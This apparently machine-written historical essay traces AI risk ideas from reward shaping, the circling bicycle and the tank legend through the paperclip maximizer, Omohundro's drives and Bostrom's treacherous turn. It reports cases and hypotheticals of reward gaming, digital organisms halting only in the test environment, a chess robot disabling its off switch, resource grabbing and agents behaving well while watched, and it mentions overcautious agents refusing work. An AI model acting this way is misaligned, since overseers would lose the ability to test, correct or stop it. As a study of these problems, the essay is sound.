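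The bicycle is the best documented of these cases, because the experimenters described it in the year they published their results, but later accounts changed it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, called the circles tiny, although a circle with a radius of 20 metres is about 126 metres round. In lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the extra reward is for balancing, and the bicycle may circle because turning towards the goal risks a fall. That could also happen, but it is a different mistake from the original, in which the bicycle kept collecting a reward for progress that it then undid.

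The story of the soccer robot also comes from Ng and his colleagues. David Andre and Astro Teller had rewarded the robot for touching the ball, since possession is important in soccer, and it learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Ng's paper cites a personal communication, so the written evidence is second-hand, though the paper names the people involved and dates from about the time of their work.

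Andre and Teller's *Evolving Team Darwin United* describes the simulated soccer team they evolved for the 1998 RoboCup competition and reports no such behaviour. Their scoring rules would have discouraged it. Getting near the ball was worth at most a thousandth of a point and kicking it at most a hundredth, while a goal was worth a whole point and winning far more. A player also earned credit for a kick only if it saw the ball roll just out of kicking range, so tapping the ball on the spot earned nothing. Andre and Teller explain the small rewards only as help for teams that could not yet score, though the rules look like precautions by people who had already watched a player hover over the ball. Because the team played in a simulation, the robot in the famous story may never have been a physical machine.

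### Making the circle worthless

Andre and Teller kept their other rewards too small to compete with the reward for scoring a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell found that rewards of any size could be used safely if the learner lost what it had gained whenever it undid its progress.

Klassen's example has four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. A straight ride makes three moves before reaching the goal, so it scores 97. The designer adds 3 points for every move forward to encourage the learner. Moving from the first position to the second and back now loses 2 points and earns 3, so every round trip gains 1 point. The last column of the table shows what happens if a move backward also loses the 3 points.

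| Route | Original reward | 3 extra for each forward move | 3 extra forward, 3 less backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| 1 round trip, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 10 round trips, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| 100 round trips, then the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

In the third column, the learner should never arrive, because another round trip always increases its score. In the last column, every route scores exactly 9 points more than in the original problem, so the straight ride is best again.

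To make this general, Ng and his colleagues give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which works like height on a hill. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the extra reward is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the present value of a point received one step later. In the table, $\gamma = 1$. The four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9.

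The formula needs the discount factor because most learners prefer early rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a move from the first position to the second earns $0.9 \times 3 - 0 = 2.7$. The move back earns $0.9 \times 0 - 3 = -3$, but it comes one step later, so it counts as $0.9 \times (-3) = -2.7$ and cancels the first reward. If the designer had used the plain difference in potential, the learner would have gained 3 and then lost only 2.7, so it could have collected extra reward by circling between the two positions.

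The same cancellation happens on every route. After $n$ moves from $s_0$ to $s_n$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials have limits, the first term fades away over a long run. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the learner starts. No choice it makes can change that total, so the plan that was best without the extra rewards is still best with them.

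Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that for any extra reward without this form, there is some task in which the policy that earns the most reward is no longer the best by the original standard. Another formula may still work for a designer who knows the task well.

The designer must still choose good potentials. Klassen notes that the ideal potential of a state is the total reward the best policy would earn from there, but a designer who already knew that total would have little need to train a program. In one experiment, Ng and his colleagues used a rough estimate. Their learner crossed a grid, and each attempted move succeeded 80 per cent of the time, so they set the potential of each square to minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. In a grid 10 squares wide, the starting corner is 18 moves from the goal and has a potential of −22.5.

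Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that how much shaping helps in practice also depends on the learner's initial estimates and the task's own rewards. The theorem guarantees that shaping won't change which policy is best, but not that a learner will find that policy quickly.

The theorem also cannot repair a bad objective, because it preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward is mistaken. If Dantzig had used shaping to steer a learner towards the highest score in his diet problem, it would just have learned to choose the bouillon cubes faster.

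### Dirt and deleted files

Stuart Russell, who proved the theorem with two colleagues, had already described a loop of this kind in his textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A footnote in the first edition (1995) warns against scoring a cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it collects, because a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. The better-known version, in which the vacuum cleaner dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again, first appears in the second edition (2003).

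The cleaner that dumps dirt and collects it again is a thought experiment, and nobody reported a real machine that did this. Suppose a floor gathers a kilogram of dirt a day and the machine scores one point for each kilogram it collects. A machine that simply cleans the floor scores 1. One that also empties its bag onto the floor and cleans up again 20 times scores 21, but leaves the floor no cleaner. If the score subtracts whatever the machine dumps, the total falls back to 1, for the same reason that circling yields no net reward under the formula. The textbook's advice is to measure what people want, which is a clean floor.

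*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) discusses an agent that reaches its goal once but does damage on the way. In one example, a user tells a *softbot*, or software robot, to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without copying them to tape. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steam roller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. Both examples are hypothetical, unlike the story of DWIM deleting files at Xerox.

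The softbot only has to free a limited amount of space, so it has no reason to keep deleting files once disk use reaches 89 per cent, and Minsky's argument about endless demand for computers doesn't apply to it. It still does harm because the request includes nothing about which files matter.

Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of standing instruction. A *dont-disturb* condition that holds when the agent starts must still hold after every step of its plan. A *restore* condition may fail along the way but must hold again at the end, so an agent that opens a closed drawer should close it afterward. The agent gives dont-disturb conditions priority over the user's orders, and the orders priority over restore conditions.

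One dont-disturb condition for the softbot might be that every file either still exists or is on tape. Before the planner adds a step that deletes a paper, it checks the step's effects against this condition and finds a conflict. It can copy the paper to tape first, which satisfies the condition, or refuse the step and look for another way to free space. If neither works, it must refuse the user's request.

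This method prevents only harm that someone has thought to list. Wiener's failsafe pump and Dantzig's cap on bouillon cubes have the same weakness. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent has all the relevant information about its world, that nothing else changes that world and that every action has a predictable result. They considered having the agent rank all outcomes from better to worse, but worried that it might have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Instead, their agent would accept any plan that reached the goal within the limits.

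Their paper also documents a link between the science fiction of the 1940s and 1950s and technical research. Weld and Etzioni quote Asimov's three laws, cite "Runaround" and take their title from him. But they were wary of the clause that forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. An agent that took it seriously might refuse useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent, and they expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. In Jack Williamson's fiction, humanoids built to protect people had stopped them from doing ordinary things that carried any risk.

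### What researchers told one another

Few of these cases reached print when they happened because, according to the 2018 collection by Lehman and his colleagues, researchers usually treated a program's trick as a bug, fixed it and published the later results. The stories survived as an "oral tradition", which they call inefficient and prone to error and loss. The soccer robot, which reached print because three other researchers needed an example, fits this account well.

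One story in the collection comes from Charles Ofria, who studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to stop mutations from making them copy themselves faster, so his system tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms got faster anyway. Ofria found that they had evolved to recognize the inputs in the test environment and stop copying themselves there, so the system did not remove them.

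As with EURISKO's H59, no organism had to understand the test. Only mutants that happened to stop when given the test inputs survived. The program in Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* also played dead, but there is no evidence that the novel influenced Ofria's story.

The accounts in the collection came from people who were involved, so they are better evidence than rumour. But those people chose their most entertaining memories, sometimes decades later, which means the collection can't show how often such incidents happened.

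### The network that learned the weather

The most famous story in this folklore has no known witness. In the usual version, the US Army wants a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers train it on photographs with and without tanks, and it classifies them all correctly. It also succeeds on photographs they had set aside for testing, but then fails in the field. The researchers discover that they had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

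The earliest known printed versions of the story date from 1992. *Detecting Tanks* quotes one from the article "What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do", which sets the story in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network of the late 1950s and 1960s, and already calls it a "legend". Fraser (1998) tells it at greater length, with the test photographs locked in a vault. Readers in an online discussion, *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, looked for a source but found none earlier than 1992. They also noticed that Fraser had warned that the story might be apocryphal.

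*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions, which disagree about almost everything except the tanks.

| Year of telling | What the network had to tell apart | What it used instead |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Real tanks and plywood ones | Clouds |
| 2007 | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sunshine or grey winter days |
| 2008 | Forest with and without tanks | Cloudy or sunny days |
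| 2011 | Forest with and without tanks | Differently developed film |
| 2012 | Scenes with and without tanks | Morning or afternoon shadows |
| 2017 | American and Russian tanks | Brightness |

The versions also differ on the date. Some describe a perceptron, and others describe a 1980s network trained by a different method. If they all came from one report, they should at least have the same machine and decade.

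*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that the story may have begun with a question at a conference in the 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin apparently asked a speculative question about what might have gone wrong in some early research of this kind. The researchers had in fact chosen their photographs in a way that avoided the problem. But the research then became classified and nobody followed it up, so people could have come to retell his question as something that happened. This is a reconstruction, and the lack of a source doesn't prove that no army laboratory ever made the mistake, but after a search this thorough, nobody should cite the story as a real event.

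In 2011 Marvin Minsky told the version of the tank story with the film, and also a story about a friend in Italy who had trained a perceptron to distinguish Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one corner of the page, though he was unsure which corner, were enough to tell them apart. His friend checked and confirmed it. Minsky was recalling this decades later, but he claimed to have seen the scores himself, while nobody claims to have seen the evidence for the tank story.

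The tank story also differs from the circling bicycle because the army's stated objective, to label photographs correctly, was exactly what it wanted, and the fault was in the photographs. The chance of guessing 100 of them correctly is about 1 in $10^{30}$, so the test in the vault ruled out luck. But the test photographs came from the same two days as the rest, so the weather could still explain the result. More practice rides would only have made the bicycle better at circling, whereas better photographs would have exposed the army's mistake.

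Such legends can form easily. In 2016, for example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier, a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, to find out whether people would notice. In June 2017 a writer retold this as the story of a network that had learned the wrong thing by accident.

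## How the stories became named threat models, 1996–2015

In the late 1990s a small group of futurists began telling stories like these about a machine far more intelligent than any person. In their versions, the machine took over every resource it could reach, whatever its goal, even if the goal was as pointless as making paperclips. By 2014 the stories had names such as "perverse instantiation", and a bestselling book treated them as ways the human race might end.

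### Arguments on the Extropians list

Many of these writers met on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) critically describes the Extropians as a group of futurists centred in California who wanted to push ahead with every technology as fast as possible. Nick Bostrom, then a philosophy student in London, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager with plans for building an AI, both posted there. Muehlhauser, who collected the posts while compiling his timeline, reports that subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. The public archive begins in 1996, so there may be no public record of stories from the list's first five years.

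In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, an essay he revised until September 1998, Bostrom (1997) imagined a superintelligence, a mind that drastically outperforms the best humans in every way. People ask it to solve a difficult physics problem and reward it with pleasure. Bostrom argued that if the machine can rewire itself, it will turn on the pleasure directly and ignore the physics problem. He proposed making the solution itself the machine's ultimate goal. Pleasure would not solve the problem, so the machine would have no reason to tamper with itself.

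The remedy leaves a machine whose only goal is a hard intellectual one, much like Minsky's perfect chess player. Bostrom presented it as the version that works. Elsewhere in the essay he listed an "increase of computational resources" among the practical purposes a superintelligence might have, but he did not connect the two ideas. He cited two of Minsky's works on other subjects, so he had read Minsky, but apparently had not heard the chess remark.

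The essay also has a story, which Bostrom calls "somewhat ludicrous", about a religion that comes to dominate a civilization. Like the machine in the paperclip story, its followers transform as much of the universe as they can into whatever they value most, perhaps giant centrifuges that spin trillions of copies of a prayer.

In September 1998, Hal Finney, a programmer, described on the list how a superintelligence might end up with a pointless goal. He was discussing a series of machines that each design a better successor, and he worried that one of them might develop a hobby and direct the skills of later machines into "the superhuman equivalent of inventing anagrams". The goal in his example arises during this process, not from a badly worded instruction. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that there were "considerably less optimistic formulations of that disaster". He thought that a machine redesigning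 itself should leave its own goals alone at first, and that once it was more intelligent than people, they would have to rely on it to avoid such mistakes.

That December, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would probably recognize what was good but might not be motivated to act on it. He therefore wanted designers to build in moral drives that gave great weight to human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer" and asked Bostrom to define "human". He argued that if the definition was too rigid, the machine might keep people alive for trillions of years and forbid them to change themselves even enough to relieve their boredom. He predicted that, if people were lucky, the result would be "a world of twisted, insane genies obeying every order".

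Yudkowsky's example is a parable about a runaway optimizer, and it resembles Jack Williamson's story about humanoids who protect people from everything. Yudkowsky's solution was to have the machine work out the correct values by reasoning. The contents page of his design from that year, "Coding a Transhuman AI", lists a section called "No Asimov Laws", so he knew Asimov's laws, the best-known set of built-in rules, and had rejected them.

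In February, Yudkowsky (1999) went further and argued that superintelligences probably wouldn't have goal systems at all, and that he could write an AI that operated without initial goals. Bostrom (1999) replied that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, so an intelligent agent has goals by definition. He gave the example of a shrewd military commander who has no emotions but knows that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

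A few days later Bostrom described an imaginary robot called RatioBot, which moves around on a computer screen. It has a long list of possible screen states, each with a number for its value. A second component simulates every possible sequence of ten moves, and the robot carries out the one that leads to the state with the highest value. If it has four possible moves at each step, it compares $4^{10}$, or about a million, sequences. An improved version, RatioBotII, looks further ahead and sets itself intermediate targets. Bostrom called the numbers on the list fundamental values and the targets merely a means to them.

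RatioBot is an optimizer in the sense used here, with the score $V$ written out line by line as a list. Its search works the same way whatever the list contains, so it would work equally well if the list gave the top value to a screen full of paperclips. Bostrom made the same argument in print four years after the message, which didn't include it.

Yudkowsky eventually accepted Bostrom's view that intelligence does not guarantee good motives. In December 2004 he wrote that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences).

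### Subgoals and supergoals

Yudkowsky had begun to change his position by 2001, when the Singularity Institute published his *Creating Friendly AI*. The institute was formed in July 2000, according to a history on LessWrong, a website for discussing rationality and AI. The book includes a version of the Riemann hypothesis story, in which a machine converts the solar system into computers to find a proof. This version depends on a distinction between a supergoal, which the machine pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal, which it pursues only as a means.

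Yudkowsky described two ways the catastrophe could happen. In one, the machine's supergoal is to help people, and finding the proof is a subgoal because somebody asked for it. Destroying the solar system would then be a mistake by the machine's own standards, caused by failing to think far enough ahead. He suggested that the machine check how many grams of matter a plan would affect, and think longer about plans that affected a lot. He also expected such mistakes to become less likely as the machine grew more intelligent, because a machine clever enough to take the solar system apart could work out that the person who wanted the proof would object.

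In the other, the programmers have made the proof the machine's only supergoal. More intelligence doesn't help, because the machine has made no mistake by its own standards. Yudkowsky thought only "sheer gibbering stupidity" would lead anyone to do this, but he found milder versions common among people who wanted to control AI by giving it direct orders. A person who wants a proof also wants somebody alive to read it, but an order to find the proof doesn't include that.

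He took comfort in the thought that programmers would see many harmless mistakes in the laboratory before a catastrophic one. That holds if a machine makes the same kinds of mistakes under observation as it does elsewhere. Charles Ofria's digital organisms give reason to doubt this, because they stopped copying themselves only in the test environment.

The book also generalizes Minsky's point about chess. Yudkowsky calls a subgoal *convergent* if it helps with many different supergoals, and his examples include improving oneself and turning all available matter into computers. The extra benefit from using the last planet might be tiny, but a machine would still use it unless its goals gave some value to the planet as it is. He notes exceptions, since a machine has no reason to survive if its task is permanently finished or its goal is to end itself. He concludes that convergent subgoals "are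 not a killer problem" because they cannot override a good supergoal.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) listed the story among threats to humanity's survival, under the heading of badly programmed superintelligence. Someone tells a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom attributed the disaster to elevating a subgoal to a supergoal, using both Yudkowsky's explanation and his terms. Good and Vinge had argued that superintelligent machines could be dangerous, but Bostrom gave a specific way of getting the goal wrong its own entry, alongside nuclear war and engineered disease.

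### Who thought of the paperclips

In a short conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) uses paperclips as an example twice. He first argues that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be completely arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later, he describes a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing a machine's goals, and the machine turns the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

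Wiener's war machine and Dantzig's diet program had goals that somebody might sensibly want. Making paperclips is too dull a goal for anyone to blame the disaster on ambition or militarism. LessWrong's entry on the subject similarly says that the goal seems to carry little danger or emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. But nobody would ask for unlimited paperclips, so the story does little to explain how a machine would come to have that goal.

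Bostrom expected the machine to resist because of an argument he originally meant as reassurance. If an agent wants X, it will not choose to become an agent that wants Y, because there would then be less X. He concluded that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly. The same reasoning implies that a paperclip machine would be very hard to correct. He limited the argument to minds with a clearly identified top goal, and doubted that it applied to people, who may not have one.

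Bostrom's paper has the first published paperclip story, but Yudkowsky had mentioned the idea before the paper appeared. On 11 March 2003 he referred on the Extropians list to a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Archived copies of Bostrom's website show that the paper went online between 29 July and 5 August, around the time of the conference in Baden-Baden (28 July to 2 August). But Bostrom must have written it some time before the conference, perhaps before March. He cites Yudkowsky in the paper on two other subjects and credits nobody for the paperclips.

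Yudkowsky believes that he described the idea in an even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered \$200 to anyone who could find it. No one has found one. Searches of the Extropians archive and of SL4, a list that Yudkowsky founded in 2000, have turned up no mention of paperclips before March 2003. His casual tone in the March 2003 message suggests that the idea was not new to him, but the two men knew each other's work and could have discussed the idea in private.

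Editors of the reference pages have changed who gets credit for the paperclip maximizer. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* once stated that Bostrom described it first. In LessWrong's later entry, the revision history shows that an editor replaced a credit to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky with one to Yudkowsky alone. These edits are not evidence about what happened in 2003.

The two men have also drawn different lessons from the example. According to LessWrong's current entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, many readers thought it was about someone who tells a machine to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said he meant a case in which the designers aim at a different goal, but the machine's internal workings produce one that looks random to them. The machine might most value a tiny molecular shape that happens to resemble a paperclip. The entry now uses the name "squiggle maximizer"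 to avoid the confusion.

On this later reading, nobody stated the goal, even badly, so the story is not a runaway-optimizer parable and is closer to Finney's machine with its anagrams. But Yudkowsky's writing at the time doesn't settle which version he had in mind. Yudkowsky (2004) advised on SL4 that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process", which sounds like a warning to a designer who chooses the goal.

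### The chess robot's drives

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any advanced system that pursues goals will protect itself, keep people from modifying its goals, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives. Designers don't have to put them in, because they follow from having a goal and being able to plan.

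His main example was a chess-playing robot. In his conference talk on the paper, reproduced in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he warned that without very careful design such a robot would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and try to steal resources. In a later page on his website, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot would seek computing power to run its algorithms and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It would also want to spread out its copies so that losing any one of them would matter less.

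Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument for self-protection to a single step in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play when it is off, so it should try to stay on. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, but that members of his audiences had stood up red in the face and screamed at him.

Suppose the robot gets a point for each win and expects 1,000 more wins if it stays on. Disabling its off switch would take enough time to win five games, so it expects 995 points if it disables the switch and none if somebody turns it off tonight. Its owners could offer it points for being turned off. If they offered 900, it would still disable the switch, and if they offered 1,100, it would do better to provoke them into turning it off. An offer of exactly 995 would leave it indifferent, but the right figure would change whenever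 its expected wins changed.

The claim about resources is just as simple. Let $X(r)$ be the set of actions open to a machine that has resources $r$. A machine can always leave extra resources unused, so if $r'$ is larger than $r$, every action in $X(r)$ is also in $X(r')$. Therefore

$$\max_{x \in X(r')} V(x) \;\geq\; \max_{x \in X(r)} V(x)$$

for any score $V$. This is what makes the claim so general, since nothing in it depends on chess or paperclips. But the two sides may be equal. More computers don't help a machine whose goal is to switch itself off, and in other cases the gain may be too small to justify the trouble and risk of getting them. The inequality gives most machines a possible reason to acquire resources and leaves open how often that reason is strong enough to act on.

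Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that an optimization algorithm has no use or meaning outside the search space its designers defined. A chess program searches through chess positions, and more computing power won't make it search for ways to get money. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's robot plans its actions in the world and can take its own off switch into account. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will build machines with such a wide search space.

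Omohundro may not have taken the chess robot example from Minsky. At the same conference, the roboticist Ron Arkin ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he had talked about chess machines instead. Chess was the standard example of harmless AI, so anyone who wanted to show that even a harmless goal could be dangerous might well have chosen it.

### *Superintelligence*

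Bostrom brought these arguments together in *Superintelligence* (2014). The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* called it "a dense meditation" but noted that it had become a *Times* bestseller. By then two of the claims had names. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and *instrumental convergence* holds that machines with different final goals will pursue many of the same means. In a challenge reprinted by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky summed up instrumental convergence by saying that a paperclip maximizer doesn't hate people but could use their atoms. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the other formulations of orthogonality too full of jargon to judge.

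The book separates two kinds of failure that the older stories had often run together. In *perverse instantiation*, the machine fulfils the wording of its goal in a way that whoever set it would reject. Told to make people smile, it paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. In *infrastructure profusion*, the machine may produce exactly what that person wanted, but it does harm through everything it uses up along the way. For example, it converts the planet into computers to produce a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The encyclopedia entry *Nick Bostrom* recounts another example, in which a machine covers the Earth with facilities for calculating pi. Midas belongs with the first kind and Minsky's chess player with the second.

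Setting a limit seems an easy way to prevent the second kind of failure. Bostrom considers a machine that only has to make a million paperclips. It makes them, but it can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly. Suppose it scores 1 if there are a million and 0 if there are not, and it puts the chance of a miscount at one in a billion. If a recount halves that chance, its expected score rises by

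$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-9}.$$

This is a tiny improvement, but nothing else affects the score, so the machine has a reason to keep building equipment for more recounts. Even a small penalty for each recount would change that. If the penalty is $10^{-12}$ points, each of the first nine recounts gains more than it loses and the tenth does not, so the machine stops. The designers then have to make sure that the penalty covers everything they care about, which brings back the original problem.

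Press retellings lost some of this. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes the danger as coming from an agent that "lacks common sense". The machine collects paperclips, makes itself smarter so that it can collect more, buys and steals them, and perhaps eventually transforms the Earth. A reader could easily wonder how a machine that can outwit all of humanity could fail to see that nobody wanted this.

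### Would the machine know what people meant?

In a 2004 exchange on SL4, Keith Henson suggested that a paperclip machine might start thinking about what paperclips are for. It might switch from metal to plastic, then to report covers, which hold paper better, and finally give up on paper and make magnetic storage. Yudkowsky replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson was treating paperclips as a way to keep documents together, but the goal of Yudkowsky's machine was the paperclips themselves.

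Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised a stronger form of the objection in 2006. He had proposed that machines learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and treat it as their reward. Yudkowsky warned in a draft chapter that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky was "not demonstrating a general problem" and argued that a superintelligent machine would not confuse a tiny picture with a person. The published version of Yudkowsky's chapter also retells the laboratory story of the army's tank detector, noting that it may be apocryphal.

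Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, developed the point in "The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip" (2014). He disputes a scenario in which a machine told to make people happy forces them all onto drips of a pleasure chemical. The machine knows that its programmers would be horrified and that programmers make mistakes. Loosemore thought that a machine that ignored so much evidence of an error in its own instructions would ignore evidence everywhere else too, which would make it too unreliable to become intelligent or to conquer people.

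The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thought it absurd that a machine could be smart enough to rewire human brains yet cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. In his view, choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence. He also doubted that engineers clever enough to build such a machine would give it control of the world without testing it.

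The usual reply, which Bostrom makes in *Superintelligence*, is that understanding a wish does not give the machine a motive to honour it. He accepts that the machine may know what its programmers meant. But its goal is whatever they actually put into it, so their intention matters to it only as useful information. Similarly, people know that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction, and they use contraception anyway.

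RatioBot shows how this could happen without any failure of reasoning. Suppose it has been given a new component that predicts exactly how much people would approve of each outcome, and it can bring about any of three:

| Outcome | Value on RatioBot's list | People's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0 |
| One office has plenty of paperclips | 5 | 8 |
| A paperclip factory replaces the town | 60 | −90 |

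It picks the factory, just as it would have without the new component, because it compares only the numbers in the middle column. The predictions do include people trying to stop the factory. It might therefore supply the office, behave well for as long as people could interfere, and then build the factory, which Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*. A machine that understood people less well would reveal its plan sooner.

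Loosemore could answer that RatioBot is a toy. He thought a real general intelligence would have to balance huge numbers of weak constraints, and no single one could override the rest. He may be right, and if so the paperclip maximizer is a poor model of such a machine. But this is a claim about how people will build intelligent machines. Pinker's version requires it to follow from the meaning of intelligence, and it doesn't, because balancing conflicting goals presupposes that the machine has the right ones.

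A distinction Yudkowsky drew in 2001 accounts for most of the disagreement. If a machine's supergoal is to do what people want, it has reason to correct its misunderstandings, and greater intelligence helps it do so. Loosemore and Hibbard are right about such a machine. But if a machine's goal was fixed before it could understand people, it may later understand the error completely and still have no reason to correct it. Bostrom himself suggested in 2003 that people could ask a superintelligence to work out what they really meant by a request, but this assumes that the superintelligence already has the goal of helping them.

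Pinker's confidence in engineers has some support, since they test aircraft and bridges thoroughly. But Robert Morris released his worm without testing it. Testing also shows only how a machine behaves during the test, so it would be little help against a treacherous turn.

### Midas and Wiener in the mainstream

Stuart Russell did more than anyone else to bring these arguments to ordinary AI researchers, many of whom had learned the subject from the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. Its third edition, published in 2010, mentions Omohundro's chess program alongside the Riemann hypothesis example and refers readers to Yudkowsky. In his 2014 comment about Midas and unconstrained variables, Russell also made Omohundro's argument that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its assigned task.

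Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) uses the name "King Midas problem" for the problem of machines pursuing the wrong goal. It quotes Wiener's 1960 sentence about the purpose put into the machine and connects it to Samuel's checkers program. Unlike Bostrom, Russell used the old material to fault a standard method of his own field, which is to give a machine a fixed objective and have it optimize.

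Russell and his colleagues proposed as an answer a machine that tries to satisfy people's preferences but isn't sure what they are. Suppose such a machine estimates that a plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. Carrying it out is worth $7 - 6 = 1$ on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine first lets the owner decide, and the owner always judges correctly, the good plan goes ahead and the bad one doesn't. The average is then 7, which gives the machine a reason to leave its off switch alone.

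This gives the machine a reason to ask its owner, which understanding alone doesn't. The reason disappears if the machine becomes certain that its plan is good, because the owner then has nothing to tell it. It also depends on the owner's judgment. If the owner did no better than a coin toss, the value of asking would fall to 0.5, and the machine would do better to go ahead without asking. Wiener feared that people would be too slow to understand what a fast machine was doing, and an owner in that position might well be guessing.

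### What the later writers took from the earlier ones

Writers on AI risk inherited the idea of an intelligence explosion more clearly than the idea of a badly stated goal. Bostrom's 2003 paper cites Vinge's 1993 essay, which quotes Good. Bostrom's statement that superintelligence "may be the last invention humans ever need to make" is almost identical to Good's wording, although the paper doesn't cite Good. The evidence for other links is more mixed.

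| Later writer | Earlier source | Evidence | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge (1993) | Good | Quotation | The intelligence explosion |
| Yudkowsky (1998) | Asimov | Section title | Rejection of built-in laws |
| Bostrom (2003) | Vinge, Drexler, Yudkowsky | Citations | Sudden progress, nanotechnology, friendly goals |
| Drexler (2015) | Minsky | Recollection of a conversation | Chess and resource acquisition |
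| Russell (2019) | Wiener | Quotation | The purpose put into a machine |

The example could also have passed from Minsky to Yudkowsky through Drexler, who had heard the chess remark around 1990. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with praise from Drexler, so he knew of the book. That doesn't show that he passed the remark on, and Yudkowsky's text doesn't credit the example to anyone.

Some of these writings also refer to science fiction. *Creating Friendly AI* has an appendix on fiction with relevant plots, and *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* compares one variant of the scenario to James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*. Such references show what people had read, but they are weaker evidence of where an idea came from, since a writer may remember a novel only after making the argument.

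There is surprisingly little evidence of Wiener's influence before 2010. Bostrom's 2003 references don't include him. Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline begins with Samuel Butler and covers von Neumann, Turing and Good, but not Wiener. A LessWrong contributor who read Wiener's 1960 article was "struck by the strong overlap" with themes the site had been discussing for years, including Yudkowsky's essay on wishes, which suggests that the contributor had not known Wiener as a source for those themes. Bostrom did quote Wiener in an endnote to *Superintelligence*, as an exception to the rule that the founders of AI had ignored its dangers.

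Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas had changed gradually as they passed "from mind to mind" over many decades. His timeline lists them by date, which does not show that anyone passed them on. It also describes Williamson's 1947 story as a case of perverse instantiation, a term Bostrom had not yet published, so some of the continuity comes from giving old plots new names. In the comments, a reader asked whether finding out who had the ideas first was worth the effort. Muehlhauser replied that there had always been a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that he hadn't met elsewhere, and that he had not found one.

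## How the stories compare with trained AI systems, 2016–2026

Bostrom, Loosemore and Pinker argued about machines that did not exist yet, and much of their disagreement depended on how people would build them. People have since built capable systems mainly by training them. A *language model* first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of human writing. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks, and a *grader*, usually another program, scores the results. Each round makes whatever scored well more likely.

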